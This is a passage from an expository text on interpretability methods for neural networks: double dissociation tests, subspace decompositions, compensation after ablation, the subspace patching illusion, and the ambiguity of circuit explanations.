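Every criterion described so far can give a bad boundary a good score, so researchers need a separate test. The standard test is double dissociation, which neuroscientists use to study brain damage. It requires that removing each of two parts harms only that part's own function. Researchers need to remove each part in turn because one result can be misleading. If removing part A lowers accuracy by 30 points on one task and 2 points on another, the first task may just be more sensitive to any damage. If removing part B does the reverse, that sensitivity can't explain both results.

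Low dependence between two parts doesn't guarantee a double dissociation. Suppose the parts carry independent fair bits p and q, and the network outputs p AND q for one task and p OR q for another. The parts share no information, but setting either bit to 0 makes the network wrong on a quarter of inputs in both tasks. The neurons that count ducks and shadows share information, but they would show a double dissociation because the network can compute each count without the other.

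A part can also contain information that the network doesn't use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of the main gaps between finding a representation and explaining a mechanism. Saha and colleagues found an example after training ten recurrent networks to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. Linear regression found one direction that predicted motion and another that predicted colour, each explaining about 77% of the variance. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, even though the two were almost perpendicular and so looked like a clean split.

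### Reordering, rotation and general linear maps

To find parts that the networks do depend on, Saha and colleagues multiply the activation vector h by a square matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest].

The first two blocks are for the two functions, and the third keeps everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix, each of which includes the one before:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
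- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so the subspaces needn't be perpendicular.

They limit the third kind through its condition number, which is the most the matrix stretches any direction divided by the least. Without a limit, removing a block can have strange effects. For example, we can write the vector (0, 1) as 100 × (1, 0.01) − 100 × (1, 0). If those two directions belong to different blocks, removing the first leaves (−100, 0), which is 100 times as long as the original vector.

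For recurrent networks, they train Q together with two linear readouts. One must solve task A from z_A alone, and the other must solve task B from z_B alone. This training rewards blocks that contain enough information for their task, but it doesn't directly reward a dissociation. To test for one, they run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and convert the result back into ordinary activations. The table shows average accuracy on the motion and colour tasks.

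| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| the rest | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The double dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if that is negative. Here it is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or 0.28. A perfect score is nominally 1, but the realistic maximum is about 0.37, because each task has two possible answers and a network that has lost all the relevant information still gets about 50% right. Only general linear maps produced this separation, while reordering and rotation scored close to zero. The last row shows that both tasks also depend on the remaining dimensions, so the two blocks aren't self-sufficient.

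The index can miss interactions in which removing one part improves performance on the other part's task. For example, it would not fall if removing the colour block improved motion accuracy by 20 points.

### Activation functions and task pairs

The earlier scores for networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks came from a version with tanh, which squashes its input to between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues also trained a version with softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU. The table compares the two versions on the same pair of tasks.

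| Kind of split | tanh | softplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| groups of neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The softplus networks already separate these tasks by neuron. In these networks, 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. The activation function can therefore affect whether a search over neurons succeeds.

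For general linear maps, Saha and colleagues report the best scores from all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried. During training, they also kept whichever version of Q caused the largest selective drops in accuracy. Both choices favour high scores, so 0.47 is probably somewhat too high.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to pretrained models. They looked for separate subspaces for an image's content and style, and for a sentence's syntax and meaning. They trained Q on examples that share only one of the two properties, such as one scene painted in two styles, or two sentences with the same grammar but different words. Examples that share content must end up close together in the content block, and the same applies to the other properties in their own blocks.

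They then tested the blocks by retrieval, counting how many of each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block had the same style or content. The ratios below compare the intended block with the other one, so 1 means no separation. The language scores use only the nearest neighbour, and are 0 if both blocks do equally well and 1 if only the intended block finds matches.

| Kind of split | Style ratio (Swin-Base) | Content ratio (Swin-Base) | Syntax score (Pythia 410M) | Meaning score (Pythia 410M) |
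| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| groups of neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| general linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Most of the vision models followed this pattern, but no kind of matrix separated style much in the ResNet family. In the language model, rotation did nearly as well as a general linear map. The meaning score is weaker evidence than it looks, because paraphrases often share words.

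These results show that the information is separable, but not that the models process it separately. The motion and colour directions also predicted their variables well, but removing them had almost no effect. As a next experiment, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and checking whether a model stops recognising objects but still judges textures correctly.

### Can a flexible map create the separation?

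A general linear map on 256 neurons has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, so it might produce a dissociation in almost any network. To test this, Saha and colleagues compared the learned map for each motion and colour network with 100 random maps that had the same amounts of stretching, and with a map retrained on shuffled answers. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for those trained on shuffled answers. In the vision model, shuffling the content and style labels also removed the separation.

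The random maps are a fairly easy comparison, since a random subspace with a few dimensions is unlikely to contain much of what either task needs. Pairs of tasks that share computation are a harder test, because the map is fully trained on real answers. In one such pair, both tasks compared two stimuli, but only one had a delay between them. Even with the best settings, no pair of this kind scored above 0.052. The method also couldn't separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed, since the content determines the digit. So the map's flexibility alone doesn't produce a double dissociation here, although these controls don't rule out other splits that would also pass.

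### When other parts compensate

If other parts of the network make up for a removed part, ablation underestimates what that part did. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures this self-repair for an attention head with the approximation

change in logit difference ≈ −(head's direct effect) + self-repair.

A logit is a model's score for a possible next token, and the logit difference is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's. If a head directly adds 2 to this difference but removing the head lowers the difference by only 0.5, self-repair accounts for the other 1.5.

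Self-repair can hide a correct boundary, because removing one of two modules has no effect if the other can do the job alone. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists dealt with this in mice preparing a movement. When they briefly silenced the motor planning area in one hemisphere, its activity recovered, but when they silenced it in both hemispheres, activity didn't recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Removing parts of a network together as well as separately can reveal the same kind of redundancy.

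It also matters whether the compensating part was active before the removal. A backup that switches on only after damage may be independent of the removed part in normal use. But if the compensating part always opposes the other part in proportion to that part's strength, the two interact on every input. Removing the other part then also removes the opposition, which looks like repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence for counterweights in four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually changed the strength of these neurons' signal to distinguish counterweights, which should respond in proportion to it, from backups, which should do nothing until it falls below some level. Of 81 downstream neurons and directions,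 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The researchers had selected the 81 for writing words related to truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different.

Opposition between parts also seems common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. This is another reason not to treat single layers as modules.

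But some compensation happens through indirect connections. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time made backup heads respond more strongly. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to those backup heads made this response disappear or slightly reverse, so the backup heads must have been reacting to changes that reached them by other routes.

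Ablation can also exaggerate a part's role. Hu and colleagues note that temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits that can work without the region once they adjust.

### What does setting a neuron to zero do?

The replacement value can change the meaning of an ablation, not just its strength. Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value v on a common scale. If a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, the dose is

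λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron its activation from the other prompt.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which pushes the signal past its value for "false". On the false statement the dose is 1.5, which strengthens the original signal. Setting the neuron to 3, the midpoint, would remove the signal from both statements. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4, setting it to that average would remove only half of the signal on the true statement and reverse it at half strength on the false one.

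The same concern applies to the softplus networks, because softplus outputs are always positive and zero isn't a normal value for their neurons. Repeating the test with average values, or with values from other trials, would show how much the dissociation depends on using zero. However, combining values from other inputs can also create states that the network never reaches, as the earlier example of the disc showed.

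### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a subspace can change the output as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden neurons:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x),  output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The signal passes through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Now run the network on x = 1 and patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from x = 5. Along this direction, the two activation vectors differ by 4/√2. Adding that difference gives

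(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1).

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃. In the patch, information from h₁, which has no effect on the output, activates h₂, which normally carries no information.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way, in this case making the model prefer the wrong name. The scores measure how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name.

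| What they patched | One MLP layer | Residual stream after that layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

When Makelov and colleagues patched the whole MLP layer, the model did slightly better, so the layer doesn't seem to carry the information about the names' positions. Patching the learned direction still had a large effect, but most of it disappeared when they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. MLP layers are especially prone to this because they have more neurons than output dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, the output weights map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it genuine.

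### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects directions everyone regards as correct. In the small network, the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would count h₃ itself as illusory.

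However, this result depends on not rescaling the shorter vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it gives an output of 5. It also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because a network with one output reads only one direction. Either version of the check therefore fails to distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions' roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

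Wu and colleagues are also unconvinced by the GPT-2 result, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues argue that the shift in the model's preference is a better measure, because several components usually contribute to one answer. There is also a disagreement about goals, since the pathway a patch uses matters for drawing module boundaries but may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

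*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a simpler comparison, patching the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we divide the state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is negative.

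For example, suppose the state changes by (1, 0) between two inputs, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction 22.5 degrees above the horizontal changes it by 1.21, and patching only the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. Patching the first direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs.

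In six small language models, directions from distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. This happened mainly because the training objective rewards larger effects without limit. Training the directions to match a target effect instead removed most of the excess. The excess remained on new examples of the same kind but often disappeared on new examples with a different form.

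By this comparison, even the effect of the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine is inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%. An excess therefore doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, but it does make a large effect weak evidence for a good boundary. Methods that don't use effects during training, such as neighbor distance minimization, are less prone to inflating them.

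### Further checks

Researchers can strengthen the case for a split with several other checks.

- Compare it with random partitions of the same sizes. The clusters that Hod and colleagues found in image networks looked less convincing after this comparison, while Wang's community of heads in GPT-2 did far more than random groups.
- Train the network again from new random weights. The motion and colour dissociation appeared across ten networks, with a standard deviation of only 0.026 in the index. Repeating only the decomposition is a weaker check, and the parameter components of Bushnaq and colleagues matched only moderately well between runs.
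- Change the inputs. Saha and colleagues tested their image subspaces on pictures with one object's outline and another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. The content subspace still grouped images by shape. The test of style was less informative because both subspaces retrieved textures well.
- Predict interventions that played no part in finding the split. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to three doses, then predicted the effects of doses halfway between them. The median error was within 9% of each component's range of responses. However, the response levelled off at stronger doses, so the predictions hold only within the normal range of activations.

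The last check is the most demanding, because a split can pass only if researchers can use it to make predictions about cases they haven't tried. Predictions about untested pairs of modules would be even more useful than predictions about intermediate doses, since a split is supposed to make interactions between modules negligible.

### Several splits can pass the same tests

Even a perfect double dissociation leaves much of the boundary between modules undecided. Suppose a network has some neurons that only task A needs, some that only task B needs, and 20 that neither needs. Each of those 20 can go in either module, so more than a million partitions get the same score. The test also can't show whether module A is one mechanism or several. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablation can show that a function depends on a part, but multiple accounts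 of what the part computes may fit the same effect.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network that computed XOR and was small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own, and each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways, meaning that replacing the relevant activations with those from other inputs always changed the output as expected from the algorithm.

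Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on more tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, probably because it left less of the network unused.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so many circuits can get them all right, whereas language models have to handle far more varied inputs. The test was also lenient, because it removed everything outside a circuit at once. The adversarial ablations that Bushnaq and colleagues used would probably reject many of these circuits. But ambiguity also appears in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a circuit-finding algorithm found structurally different circuits when given different inputs, but that these circuits were functionally interchangeable. Someone who compared two of them might wrongly conclude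 that the model has a separate mechanism for each kind of input.

Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation among those that pass, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. Another option is to accept several explanations if each lets researchers predict and control the network well enough.

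When several splits survive testing, how much the choice between them matters depends on where they disagree. If they differ only in where they put unused neurons, the choice is harmless. If they predict different results for some new ablation, researchers can run it and reject at least one of them. If they differ in their details but agree at a coarser level, it may be better to draw boundaries at that level. Hu and colleagues cite a study of sparse autoencoders in which individual features changed between training runs, while the subspaces they occupied stayed much the same.
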